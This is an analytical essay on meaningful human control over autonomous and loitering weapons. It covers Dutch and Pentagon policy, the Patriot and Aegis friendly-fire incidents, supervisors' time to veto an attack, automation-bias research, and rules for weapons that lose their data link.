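The Dutch councils argued in unusual detail that people can control a weapon through decisions they make before launch. Their 2015 definition covers a weapon that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it on the understanding that "an attack, once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". This definition is narrower than the Pentagon's. It excludes the Goalkeeper, a gun that defends Dutch frigates against missiles, because the crew can switch it off. The councils thought the Harpy was one of the few existing weapons that met the definition.

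They nevertheless believed that such a weapon could be under "meaningful human control", because they distinguished between two loops. In the *narrow loop*, the weapon selects and attacks a particular target alone. The *wider loop* is the whole targeting process. In NATO this has six steps: setting objectives, developing and ranking targets, analysing the available weapons, deciding and assigning forces, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. People run all six. On this view, the decision to use force comes earlier, when the commander deploys the weapon, and the weapon then carries out rules that people wrote.

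The councils pointed out that soldiers have lacked a perfect live view of their targets since the invention of the catapult. They required three things for meaningful control, which they took from a paper by the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre:

- people make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to use it lawfully;
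- the weapon has been through realistic tests, and its users are properly trained.

The commander must know how often the sensors misread a signal and what else might fit the target profile, and must not deploy the weapon if it does not suit the situation. The councils expected most lawful uses to be against military vehicles, ships and aircraft in places with few or no civilians.

### The objection about targets found after launch

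Amoroso and Tamburrini call the Dutch approach "overly permissive" in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, which they wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons. They accept that the wider loop may have some relevance to *deliberate targeting*, in which planners already know that a target exists and where it is. It helps little with *dynamic targeting*, in which the weapon attacks targets that turn up later, because the planners had no particular target to assess.

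Loitering makes this worse because the facts that justified a launch can change while the munition circles. The state still owes civilians a duty of care but has given up the means to fulfill it. Amoroso and Tamburrini also cite the ICRC, which held that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what the law requires.

The tank example supports them. Before launch, the commander can estimate 1.6 wrong matches but cannot know which vehicles will be wrongly matched. An operator who looked at each match could reject most of the wrong ones and still let the attacks on the tanks go ahead. That would improve the ratio of tanks to civilian vehicles attacked, which a smaller search area alone cannot do.

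Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a default in which a person chooses every target, perhaps from a list that a computer suggests. States could agree on exceptions based on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. A person could merely approve the machine's choice if planners already know the target, or supervise the weapon and veto its attacks if it is defending ships or bases. Amoroso and Tamburrini would never accept a weapon that needs no human involvement after activation.

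That last rule is probably too strict if civilians are the only concern. A munition that hunts radars for half an hour over empty desert poses little danger to them. But Amoroso and Tamburrini have two other reasons for the rule: they want a person to be answerable for each attack, and they think machines should not decide to kill even soldiers. The second reason is much weaker when the target is an unattended radar, and they suggest treating uninhabited targets differently.

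The councils' 2015 report contains a partial reply. They wrote that a long interval between activation and attack calls for more restraint, and that a commander cannot later use the interval as an excuse. If the commander can't foresee what will enter the area, the launch is unlawful. For a crowded town, then, the wider loop should lead to the same answer as the critics' rule. But it relies on the commander to refuse to launch, and the councils didn't specify how many hours or square kilometres would require a refusal.

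### How the Dutch position changed

The councils updated their advice in December 2021. In the English edition, AIV and CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), they kept the old definition, dropped the language of loops as unhelpful, and called for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons. They also adopted the critics' scale of five levels of autonomy. At the fifth level, a weapon selects and attacks targets based on goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, with no further human involvement. The councils now concluded that such a weapon is under no human control and cannot comply with the law of war.

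This comes close to conceding the objection, since it describes the kind of weapon that the wider loop was supposed to control. But the councils also reclassified the Harpy as semi-autonomous, following the French view that a weapon is fully autonomous only if it can change its own rules. As IAI advertises it, the Harpy belongs at the fifth level. The councils therefore place the same weapon on both sides of their proposed ban without explaining how that is possible.

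The councils' practical criteria are more useful. These would allow far-reaching autonomy only for a limited time, in a limited area and against clearly defined targets. They would allow more autonomy where a state keeps civilians out, and less where many civilians are present. The councils also said that designers should make the weapon deactivate if it malfunctions or exceeds its planned time or area, and that operators should be able to monitor it remotely so that they can intervene, especially if it may kill. They suggested that politicians could set some of the limits when they decide on a deployment, for example by allowing a weapon only at sea.

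In *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives* (Hoekstra and Ollongren, 2022), the Dutch government accepted the proposed ban, provided it did not cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot. The two ministers called the criteria on target, duration and area a good basis for regulation, but declined to define meaningful human control, because a missile over the open sea calls for a different degree of control than a battle in a crowded city. They did not settle whether limits on space, time and target type would amount to meaningful human control, which a member of the lower house had asked in the same parliamentary session.

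The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241 on autonomous weapons systems*, sent to the UN in April 2024, uses a definition much like the Pentagon's. It does not require that the attack be unstoppable, and it counts a weapon as autonomous if human input after activation is "merely nominal". The government would ban weapons whose effects a person cannot reasonably predict and control, possibly including those that can change their own task without approval. For other autonomous weapons, its suggested measures include limits on the time and area of operation and on the type and number of targets, and human awareness of what is happening in the area, but not an ability to abort. Dutch forces could therefore in principle use the Harpy, as an autonomous weapon, within limits. This is closer to the councils' position in 2015 than to their critics'.

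### Bounded autonomy

CNAS argued for bounded autonomy at the CCW talks. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) holds that people need enough information and time to decide whether attacks are lawful, and must be able to tell when a weapon is no longer appropriate and should stop attacking. They need not supervise the weapon in real time, but its limits must be tight enough that a failure would not be catastrophic.

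Sending fewer munitions reduces the size of a mistake more than its likelihood. If the commander in the tank example sent only four to search the full circle, and they attacked the first matches they found, the expected number of wrong attacks would fall from 1.6 to about 0.5, but one of the four could still hit a bus. There also seems to be no way to stop attacks by munitions that have no link, other than giving each a short flight or not launching the next one.

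Work's seven principles from 2021 go further in accepting limits as sufficient. In short:

1. A responsible human chain of command sets the objectives, rules and limits for every use.
2. Only people may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill, including by activating an autonomous weapon.
3. People cannot transfer responsibility for the use of force to machines.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful.
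5. Once a person has started the sequence, the weapon may complete it without oversight, within authorised limits that include space and time.
6. If the weapon's choice of target follows directly from a person's deliberate decision to carry out a lawful attack, there has been enough human judgment. Supervision is optional.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and somebody must investigate any unintended attack on non-combatants.

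Work argues that compulsory supervision would be unworkable. A single CBU-105 would need 40 operators, each with a few seconds to judge one submunition, and commanders might turn to unguided bombs that kill more civilians. This is a good argument against requiring a veto over every weapon, but it does little to answer Amoroso and Tamburrini's point about loitering, because one operator has plenty of time to watch a munition that circles for hours.

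The fourth principle is also hard to reconcile with the fifth and sixth. Work wants people to have the information they need to judge an attack on "a specific target", but an officer who launches a munition to hunt for radars or tanks does not know which one it will strike. The principle adds little to the Dutch wider loop if knowing the type of target and the area is enough, and it rules out most weapons that search for their targets if more is required.

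The history of the LOCAAS suggests that American officials once took the stricter view in practice. Engineers successfully tested the munition with a library of approved targets and a bounded search area. According to CNAS, the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially if the search grew larger or longer. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something new to attack. The search area that worried them was about half the size of the full circle in the tank example.

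## Supervising the weapon and stopping an attack

A data link and a watchful operator might have reassured the officials who rejected the LOCAAS. How much the link would have helped depends on how long an operator has to stop an attack and whether the operator would realise it needed stopping. The American armed forces have decades of experience with this in air defence, including some failures. In the best-documented failures, people had the authority and the means to stop a missile flying towards a friendly aircraft, but they let it continue because they believed the aircraft was an enemy missile.

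### Ways to stop an attack

The simplest way to stop an attack is to withhold fire. A crew can take an air-defence system out of automatic mode, or keep its launchers on standby so that they cannot fire. Withholding fire also works for weapons that nobody can contact after launch.

Once the weapon is in the air, the operator's options depend on what its designers built in. An *in-flight abort* makes a munition break off its dive or prevents a missile from hitting its target. *Diversion* sends the weapon to another area or target. *Recall* brings it back, which helps only if it can land or there is a safe place to put it, and many loitering munitions are not built to land. *Self-destruction* on command ends the flight quickly, but wreckage falls on whatever is below, so over a town an operator might do better to steer the munition into an empty field.

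American air-defence doctrine has long distinguished several orders for stopping, and they are easy to confuse:

- *Cease engagement:* the unit stops the firing sequence against a particular target, but missiles already in flight carry on.
- *Cease fire:* the unit stops firing at a target and keeps tracking it, and missiles already in flight carry on.
- *Hold fire:* an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to keep missiles already in flight from hitting the target.

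Taken literally, "cease fire" is an order to let a missile already in flight continue, even if it is chasing a friendly jet. The right order in that case is "hold fire", although it sounds much like the control status "weapons hold".

### How crews and machines divide the work

The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, has two main modes, and a single switch changes between them. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on such systems, describes both in *Patriot Wars*. In *semi-automatic* mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In *automatic* mode, it fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can abort a missile in flight in either mode. In automatic mode, Patriot is therefore what the Pentagon calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

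Hawley's main complaint is that Patriot's automatic mode is close to all-or-nothing, because it gives operators few points at which to influence the computer's reasoning. Engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies. The government would also have tolerated a lot of risk in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where airliners and friendly jets fly.

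The Army understood some of this when it fielded Patriot in 1984, and it instructed crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to defend against Iraqi Scud missiles that arrived too fast for a person to manage each step. By Hawley's account, the Army was very pleased with the results and began to trust the automatic mode without good reason.

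Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, lets the crew intervene at more points. The crew can write rules in advance that describe a threat by its speed, height or direction, and choose whether the system waits for approval or fires automatically at anything that fits. Their most important decision may be how to word the rule, which they can settle outside combat. During a fight, they watch for objects that fit the rule but aren't threats.

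Phalanx, the gun that serves as the last line of defense on many of the same ships, leaves less for people to do. Once the crew enables its automatic mode, it searches, tracks and fires by itself, though the crew can order it to stop. In January 2024 the destroyer USS *Gravely* used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. If the missile was flying at 250 m/s, it was about six seconds away, which is barely enough time for a person to understand the situation.

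The gun can also fire too quickly for anyone to intervene. During the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, the metal strips that ships use to confuse enemy radar. The Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, which was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*. The crew could have turned the gun off at any time, but a burst lasts only a few seconds.

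### How long a veto lasts

The numbers in this example are invented. A loitering munition begins its dive 1,000 m from the target, measured along its path, and flies at 80 m/s:

1,000 m ÷ 80 m/s = 12.5 seconds to impact

The link takes 1 second to carry the picture to the supervisor and the command back. The munition then needs 3 seconds to pull out of its dive:

12.5 − 1 − 3 = 8.5 seconds for a veto

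The supervisor has those 8.5 seconds to notice the dive, look at the target, decide that something is wrong and press the button. That may be enough time to recognise a school bus in the open, but probably not to decide whether the men beside a lorry are soldiers.

The time for a veto shrinks faster than the flight time, because the delays for the link and the pull-out stay the same:

| Invented case | Time to impact | Time left for a veto |
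|---|---|---|
| Dive from 1,000 m at 80 m/s | 12.5 s | 8.5 s |
| The same dive with a link delay of 4 s | 12.5 s | 5.5 s |
| The same dive at 160 m/s | 6.25 s | 2.25 s |
| Something changes when the munition is 500 m away, at 80 m/s | 6.25 s | 2.25 s |
| Something changes when it is 320 m away, at 80 m/s | 4 s | None |

Doubling the speed removes nearly three-quarters of the time for a veto. In the last 320 m, the munition is no more controllable than an artillery shell, and the supervisor cannot affect the attack even if a child runs into the road.

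If ten munitions dive at once under one supervisor, dividing the time equally gives 0.85 seconds to each, about long enough to glance at a picture. A sensible supervisor would concentrate on fewer dives. If each judgement takes 4 seconds, the supervisor can examine two dives properly and has to let the other eight continue unexamined.

Whether the munitions attack those eight targets depends on what they are set to do when the supervisor gives no command. Suppose nine of the ten targets are tanks and one is a civilian lorry, and the supervisor picks two dives at random and judges both correctly. If the munitions attack unless somebody stops them, there is an 80% chance that the lorry is among the eight that nobody checks, and all nine tanks are hit. If the munitions attack only with approval, the lorry is safe, but on average only 1.8 tanks are hit. Commanders who want the first result need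 to accept that the supervisor will watch most of the attacks without controlling them.

One way round this is a single button that aborts every dive. It needs only one judgement, so the supervisor has the whole 8.5 seconds to make it, but it also spares the tanks. Before release, commanders could instead set a minimum interval between attacks. If dives were at least 4 seconds apart, the supervisor could, in theory, just about examine each one for a short while. A limit set beforehand can therefore make later intervention more useful, and a commander who wants a real veto should probably plan the two together.

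### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, an electronic signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no answer because the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The track met every criterion for a hostile missile, so they fired in self-defence.

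The summary calls the battery's operation "autonomous" in the older military sense of a unit working without its headquarters. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States and reached its battalion only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The summary describes the crew launching the missile, so this appears to have been a human decision based on a machine's mistaken classification.

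Nobody stopped the engagement because the crew could see nothing that contradicted the computer's classification of the jet as an anti-radiation missile. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, since programmers had based them on the many types in use worldwide and not on those Iraq was known to have, and a descending jet fitted them. The battery also lacked one set of IFF codes that all coalition aircraft were using, so it could not try another way of identifying the plane.

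According to the British board, the crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how the service handled the human side of the weapon, puts the decision time at under 10 seconds. The two figures may start from different moments. A full minute would be seven times as long as the time allowed for a veto in the invented example, but the crew would still have needed a reason to spend it doubting the screen.

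*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the self-defence rules, but thought the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The British finding is more useful because a crew's compliance does not show that the rules are adequate.

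### The US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders tried to give themselves a chance to recheck targets before firing. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that the computer could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

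According to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so this was in practice an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it in the rush. The interceptor's seeker then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18.

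In Central Command's summary, unlike Hawley's account, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, and their reports made one another more confident. Hawley's version explains more, and he studied the incidents for the Army, but he wrote it many years later and plainly sympathises with the crews. If he is right, the extra safeguard failed because it depended on a setting at somebody else's console.

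Someone could still have aborted the attack after launch. An Army board thought there was enough evidence at the time to do so and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, but Central Command decided not to discipline anyone. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight, because the crew never knew for certain that they were engaging an aircraft. Three stations also agreed, which would have been hard to dismiss, and an operator who hesitated would have been risking the troops below on a hunch.

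### Why a rare error was so dangerous

Patriot's record explains some of the crews' trust. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Crews engaged all nine, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, or more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

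American Patriot units carried out only eleven engagements, and two of them (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Measured against 41,000 sorties, those two losses are about one in 20,000, an error rate most people would trust in a machine. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare mistake can account for a large share of the shots. An operator who has watched the system be right for weeks therefore can't infer how often a launch is wrong.

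The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the crews were fighting. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers controlling Patriot fire had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of their skills for tracking everything else in the sky had "atrophied". The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

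### What changed after 2003

In the quickest change, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the theatre, withdrew their right to fire even in self-defence and required specific authorisation for each engagement. That would have prevented both shootings if the authorising officer had better information, but ballistic missiles usually arrive too fast for such a request. According to Hawley, the restriction effectively removed Patriot from the fight. Iraq fired no more missiles that needed intercepting, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

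Slower reforms addressed the crews and the equipment. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the battery's major actions and to train on confusing, unannounced situations. The Army added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. It also tested a larger fire-coordination centre because officials doubted that two people in a van could still do the job. The British recommended checking every aircraft's IFF after take-off and warning pilots of any failure.

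The Army then tested new Patriot software and the coordination centre with a trained unit in 2006. Hawley took part in the evaluation and found that simulated shootings of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required performance. The request to release the software nevertheless described the system as working well and mostly omitted the human problems. Eleven years later, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script, and that the Army had not substantially lengthened training.

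His explanation is that watching a reliable machine is very hard. The general who asked for the Army study described it as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". During the quiet hours, operators lose track of what is in the sky and practise fewer of the skills they would need to take over. Changing the display helps a little, but it doesn't keep anyone alert for 24 hours, and the Army tends to move people out of these posts before they become really good at them.

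### Five minutes in the Red Sea

A more recent case shows that the problem also occurs outside automatic modes. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending an aircraft carrier in the Red Sea when its crew fired at two American F/A-18s returning from a mission, mistaking them for Houthi cruise missiles. The crew of the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

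The captain of the USS *Gettysburg* decided to shoot, and the ship brought down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet. The Navy's inquiry found his decision wrong given the information he had, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had not helped plan that day's mission.

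Several people quickly realized that something was wrong. The strike group's lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." But Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the battle watch captain gave no order to negate the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone adds that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

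Both launches happened within about a minute, so an order after five minutes could not have helped either jet. An order in the first few seconds might have prevented the second shot. Command by negation treats a superior's silence as consent, but in this case the silence was only the result of confusion.

The Navy removed the captain in January 2025 and has since spent more than $55 million fixing Aegis software, including IFF faults that also affected other ships. It also began 15 training initiatives. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) identifies a lack of joint training and "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser as causes. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for sailors speaking up when a colleague is making a mistake, and it matters for stopping an attack because the person who notices an error may have to alert the person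 who can stop the weapon.

### What experiments add

Accidents show how supervision fails, but researchers select them for study because it failed. Experiments can compare the same task with and without a machine's help.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002), had twelve people control one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. Sometimes the participants did everything by hand, sometimes the computer waited for their approval of each action, and sometimes it went ahead unless they vetoed it. The computer was always right for half the participants and right 95% of the time for the other half. Participants performed clearly better with approval than with veto or manual control. This suggests that having to approve each action keeps people engaged, though twelve people is a very small group and a swarm would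 have far more than four drones.

The evidence for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own observations, is stronger. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave 80 students a simplified flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed roughly 40% of the events it failed to mention, while those without it missed about 3% of the same events. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it.

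Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied a task closer to firing a weapon. More than 500 people across two experiments looked at images and decided whether each showed an enemy or a civilian, and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. They had less information than a Patriot crew, but they also had no colleagues at other stations confirming the robot's mistakes.

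Experience might reduce the bias. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or a computer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Short training courses are therefore a particular concern, because they may give operators just enough knowledge to trust the weapon too much.

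The most realistic test of one person directing many machines came from OFFSET, a programme on swarms of small air and ground robots in cities run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. At its final field exercise in 2021, one team's commander directed about 100 robots alone at an Army training site while sensors estimated the commander's workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker report in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that the estimate often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

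This is good evidence that one person can *direct* a hundred robots. However, the commander assigned tasks to groups, while a veto over each attack would require judging a hundred possible attacks one at a time. A commander could run the mission well and still miss nine out of ten wrong targets, because completing the mission does not measure how many errors the commander caught.

None of these tasks closely resembles combat. Students do not fear for their lives, and nobody dies if they press the wrong button. Laboratory sessions are short and full of events, so they probably understate the boredom that Patriot crews complained about. On the other hand, trained crews know their equipment and can ask one another for help. The Army's 2006 test is a useful check because it used soldiers and real consoles, and the same trouble occurred there.

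### Is a stop button control?

The Pentagon exempts certain defensive weapons from senior review partly because an operator can halt them. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch treats a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

The hypothetical dive supports Human Rights Watch's position. A supervisor with 8.5 seconds to stop one munition has some control over it, but a supervisor who must divide that time among ten has 0.85 seconds for each and practically no control, even with the same abort button. A rule that requires an abort function without setting a minimum time to use it, or a maximum number of weapons per supervisor, could therefore leave supervisors with very little control.

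Lack of time is only part of the problem. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have had a minute, and the battle watch captain in the Red Sea let almost five minutes pass. They lacked a fact that would have changed their minds, or someone to show it to them in time. Hawley goes further than Human Rights Watch, arguing that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. In his view, officials have often claimed "positive human control" when they had little more than a person present at the console.

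People also make terrible decisions without any automatic mode. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although their system had correctly recorded it climbing. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that someone on the Kuwaiti side shot down three American F-15Es in a single incident in March 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 is suspected, which would mean that a pilot made the mistake.

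These cases are a fair objection to the view that human approval makes an attack safe, but a weaker one to giving people a veto. On the *Vincennes*, the weapon needed human approval to fire and someone gave it, whereas a veto can only prevent attacks. The danger of a veto is that someone will use it wrongly or hesitate too long to let the weapon work, which Hawley also warns about. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, a crew that insists on checking each one may be overwhelmed.

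How much that matters depends on the consequences of a mistaken veto. If a ship is under missile attack, the veto could lead to the loss of the ship. A loitering munition would have to make another pass, or at worst would be lost along with a chance to hit an enemy radar. The case for letting a weapon fire unless somebody objects is therefore strong for Phalanx and much weaker for a loitering munition, which can usually climb away and wait while a person takes another look.

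## Planning for lost contact

A loitering munition can circle while a person takes another look only if its data link works. Jamming can cut that link at any moment, leaving the munition in the air with a live warhead and a working seeker. Lost link is the hardest case for a commander because the weapon may still attack but nobody can intervene, so the only control left comes from decisions made before release.

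In 2012 the Pentagon adopted a rule that semi-autonomous weapons on drones and other unmanned platforms must not pick new targets if they lose contact. It dropped the rule in 2023. Russia has since used drones that appear to have no communications link.

### What the weapon does next

A force can require any of five behaviours in advance:

| After losing contact, the weapon… | Military cost | Danger to others | Does human control survive? |
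|---|---|---|---|
| returns to a recovery point | The attack fails, and many munitions cannot land | An armed munition flies back towards friendly troops | Yes, because it attacks nothing |
| circles and waits for the link | It burns fuel and gives the enemy time to shoot it down | Low at first, then depends on what it does when fuel runs short | Yes, for as long as it waits |
| self-destructs | The force loses the munition | Wreckage falls on whatever is below | Yes, through a rule set beforehand |
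| continues, but only against a target a person chose | The force loses only the attacks for which nobody had yet chosen a target | Civilians may have arrived since, or the seeker may slip to something nearby | Partly: a person chose the target but can no longer cancel |
| continues and chooses new targets | The force loses the fewest attacks | Anything in the area that matches the profile | Only through limits on area, time and target type |

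The plan also has to set how long a silence must last before the link counts as lost, because radio contact often drops out briefly. If a munition reacts after two seconds, flying behind a hill could end its mission. If it waits two minutes while flying at 80 m/s, it covers 9.6 km without supervision before it reacts, and it may already have attacked.

An officer who approves a "wait" setting needs to know what the munition will do when the wait ends. Two munitions could circle in the same way for an hour, after which one ditches in a field and the other dives on the first lorry that resembles its target.

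Weapons that return or self-destruct when they lose contact are safer for civilians, but an enemy can trigger either response by jamming the link. If every munition destroys itself on losing contact, a jammer becomes a cheap air defence. If the weapon can choose new targets instead, jamming no longer stops the attack, but it lets the enemy choose when and where the operator loses the ability to stop it.

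The obvious compromise is to let the weapon continue against a target that a person has already chosen, as homing missiles have long done. According to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry in June described newer interceptor drones that work in much the same way. An operator selects an incoming Shahed, a type of Russian attack drone, and orders the engagement, and the interceptor can then complete it on its own. Shaheds carry no crew, so the operator will seldom have a reason to change their mind.

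### How much the compromise recovers

Take an invented attack by 20 loitering munitions in which jamming cuts off 14. Operators had already chosen targets for 7 of those 14.

- If munitions without a link return, wait or self-destruct, 6 can attack.
- If they continue against chosen targets only, 6 + 7 = 13 can attack.
- If they may also choose new targets, all 20 can attack, but 7 of them attack something that no person selected.

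The compromise allows half of the attacks that jamming would have prevented, and no munition picks its own target. Operators who expect jamming could allow more by choosing targets earlier. If they had chosen targets for 12 of the 14 before the link failed, 18 munitions could have attacked.

The earlier a target is chosen, the more time it has to move before the munition arrives. As with the tanks seen twenty minutes earlier, a munition that loses sight of its target has to search for it again, and it may find a different tank or a tractor. The rule "continue only against the chosen target" is therefore a firm limit when the target is a parked aircraft or something the seeker never loses. If the target is a vehicle that has driven out of sight, the munition can end up searching for anything similar.

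### The 2012 clause

The original DoD Directive 3000.09 set a rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms or integrated with them. Designers had to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, these weapons could engage only targets, or specific target groups, "previously selected by an authorized human operator".

That ruled out only the last of the five behaviours. A drone could still pursue a target its operator had chosen, even if a bus had since parked beside it. The clause also did not cover weapons that were autonomous from the start, such as radar-hunting munitions, but these needed senior approval anyway.

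The clause was a condition for skipping the senior review, not an absolute ban, so a service that wanted a drone to hunt for new targets after losing contact could still ask senior officials to approve it. Apparently none did for years. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. The clause therefore probably worked as a prohibition in practice, at least until that year.

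### What replaced it

The 2023 directive drops the clause and does not restate it elsewhere. The paragraph that replaces it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system", and does not mention communications. The glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, but the 2012 glossary did too.

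Much of its effect survives indirectly. If engineers deliberately program a drone to look for new targets when its link fails, the drone has an autonomous mode and still needs senior approval. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, his annotated copy of the new directive, Scharre (2023) notes that the new wording makes this clear for any weapon with an autonomous mode.

The 2012 and 2023 texts differ in how they treat drones that pick new targets by accident. Suppose an operator has chosen a particular truck, the link fails, and the drone's seeker drifts to another truck. The 2012 text required designers to prevent this. Under the 2023 text, the drone still counts as semi-autonomous and skips the review, because nobody intended it to work autonomously. Its designers only have to reduce such failures to an acceptable level. The old rule was also easier to check, since testers could jam the drone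 and see what it attacked.

The general clause on time and area helps only a little when contact is lost. It requires a weapon that cannot keep to its limits to break off or seek operator input, but losing contact does not itself breach a limit. A drone could therefore carry on as long as it stayed within its area and permitted hours. If it strayed while out of contact, it would have to break off because it could not get operator input.

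Another change in 2023 made communications links more important. The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons applied where people were on the defended ship or base. Scharre points out that those people could shut down a faulty weapon by hand. The Pentagon now also exempts some weapons that defend a base from a distance or protect uncrewed vessels. The operators of these weapons may be many kilometres away and depend on a network that an enemy can attack.

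Two definitions in the glossary suggest that a remote gun should stop firing by itself when it loses contact with its operators. The first says operators must be able to end an operator-supervised weapon's engagement even during a failure, and the second counts a loss of function caused by jamming as a failure. Operators who had lost contact could not end the engagement unless the gun stopped by itself. The Pentagon does not say this explicitly, and a service could read the definitions more loosely.

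It is unclear why the clause disappeared. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, but his note on the replacement paragraph doesn't mention the missing rule, and neither does Human Rights Watch's comparison of the two texts. A Pentagon official said that a different phrase, about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties, was deleted for technical accuracy. The drafters may have thought the lost-link clause redundant, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition meant to attack only what an operator has selected. If so, they underestimated the value of telling engineers what must happen when the link fails.

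The British, French, Chinese and NATO texts have no direct equivalent of the American clause. The French ethics committee lists self-destruction as one possible safeguard when communication fails, and British project teams may choose whether a system then stops or carries on. China's proposal that people be able to suspend a weapon "at any time" would be stricter than the American clause was.

### Spiderweb and Libya

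In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked airfields deep inside Russia with quadcopter drones. According to Just Security, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course after losing the radio signal, identify and prioritise targets with its camera, and detonate on impact.

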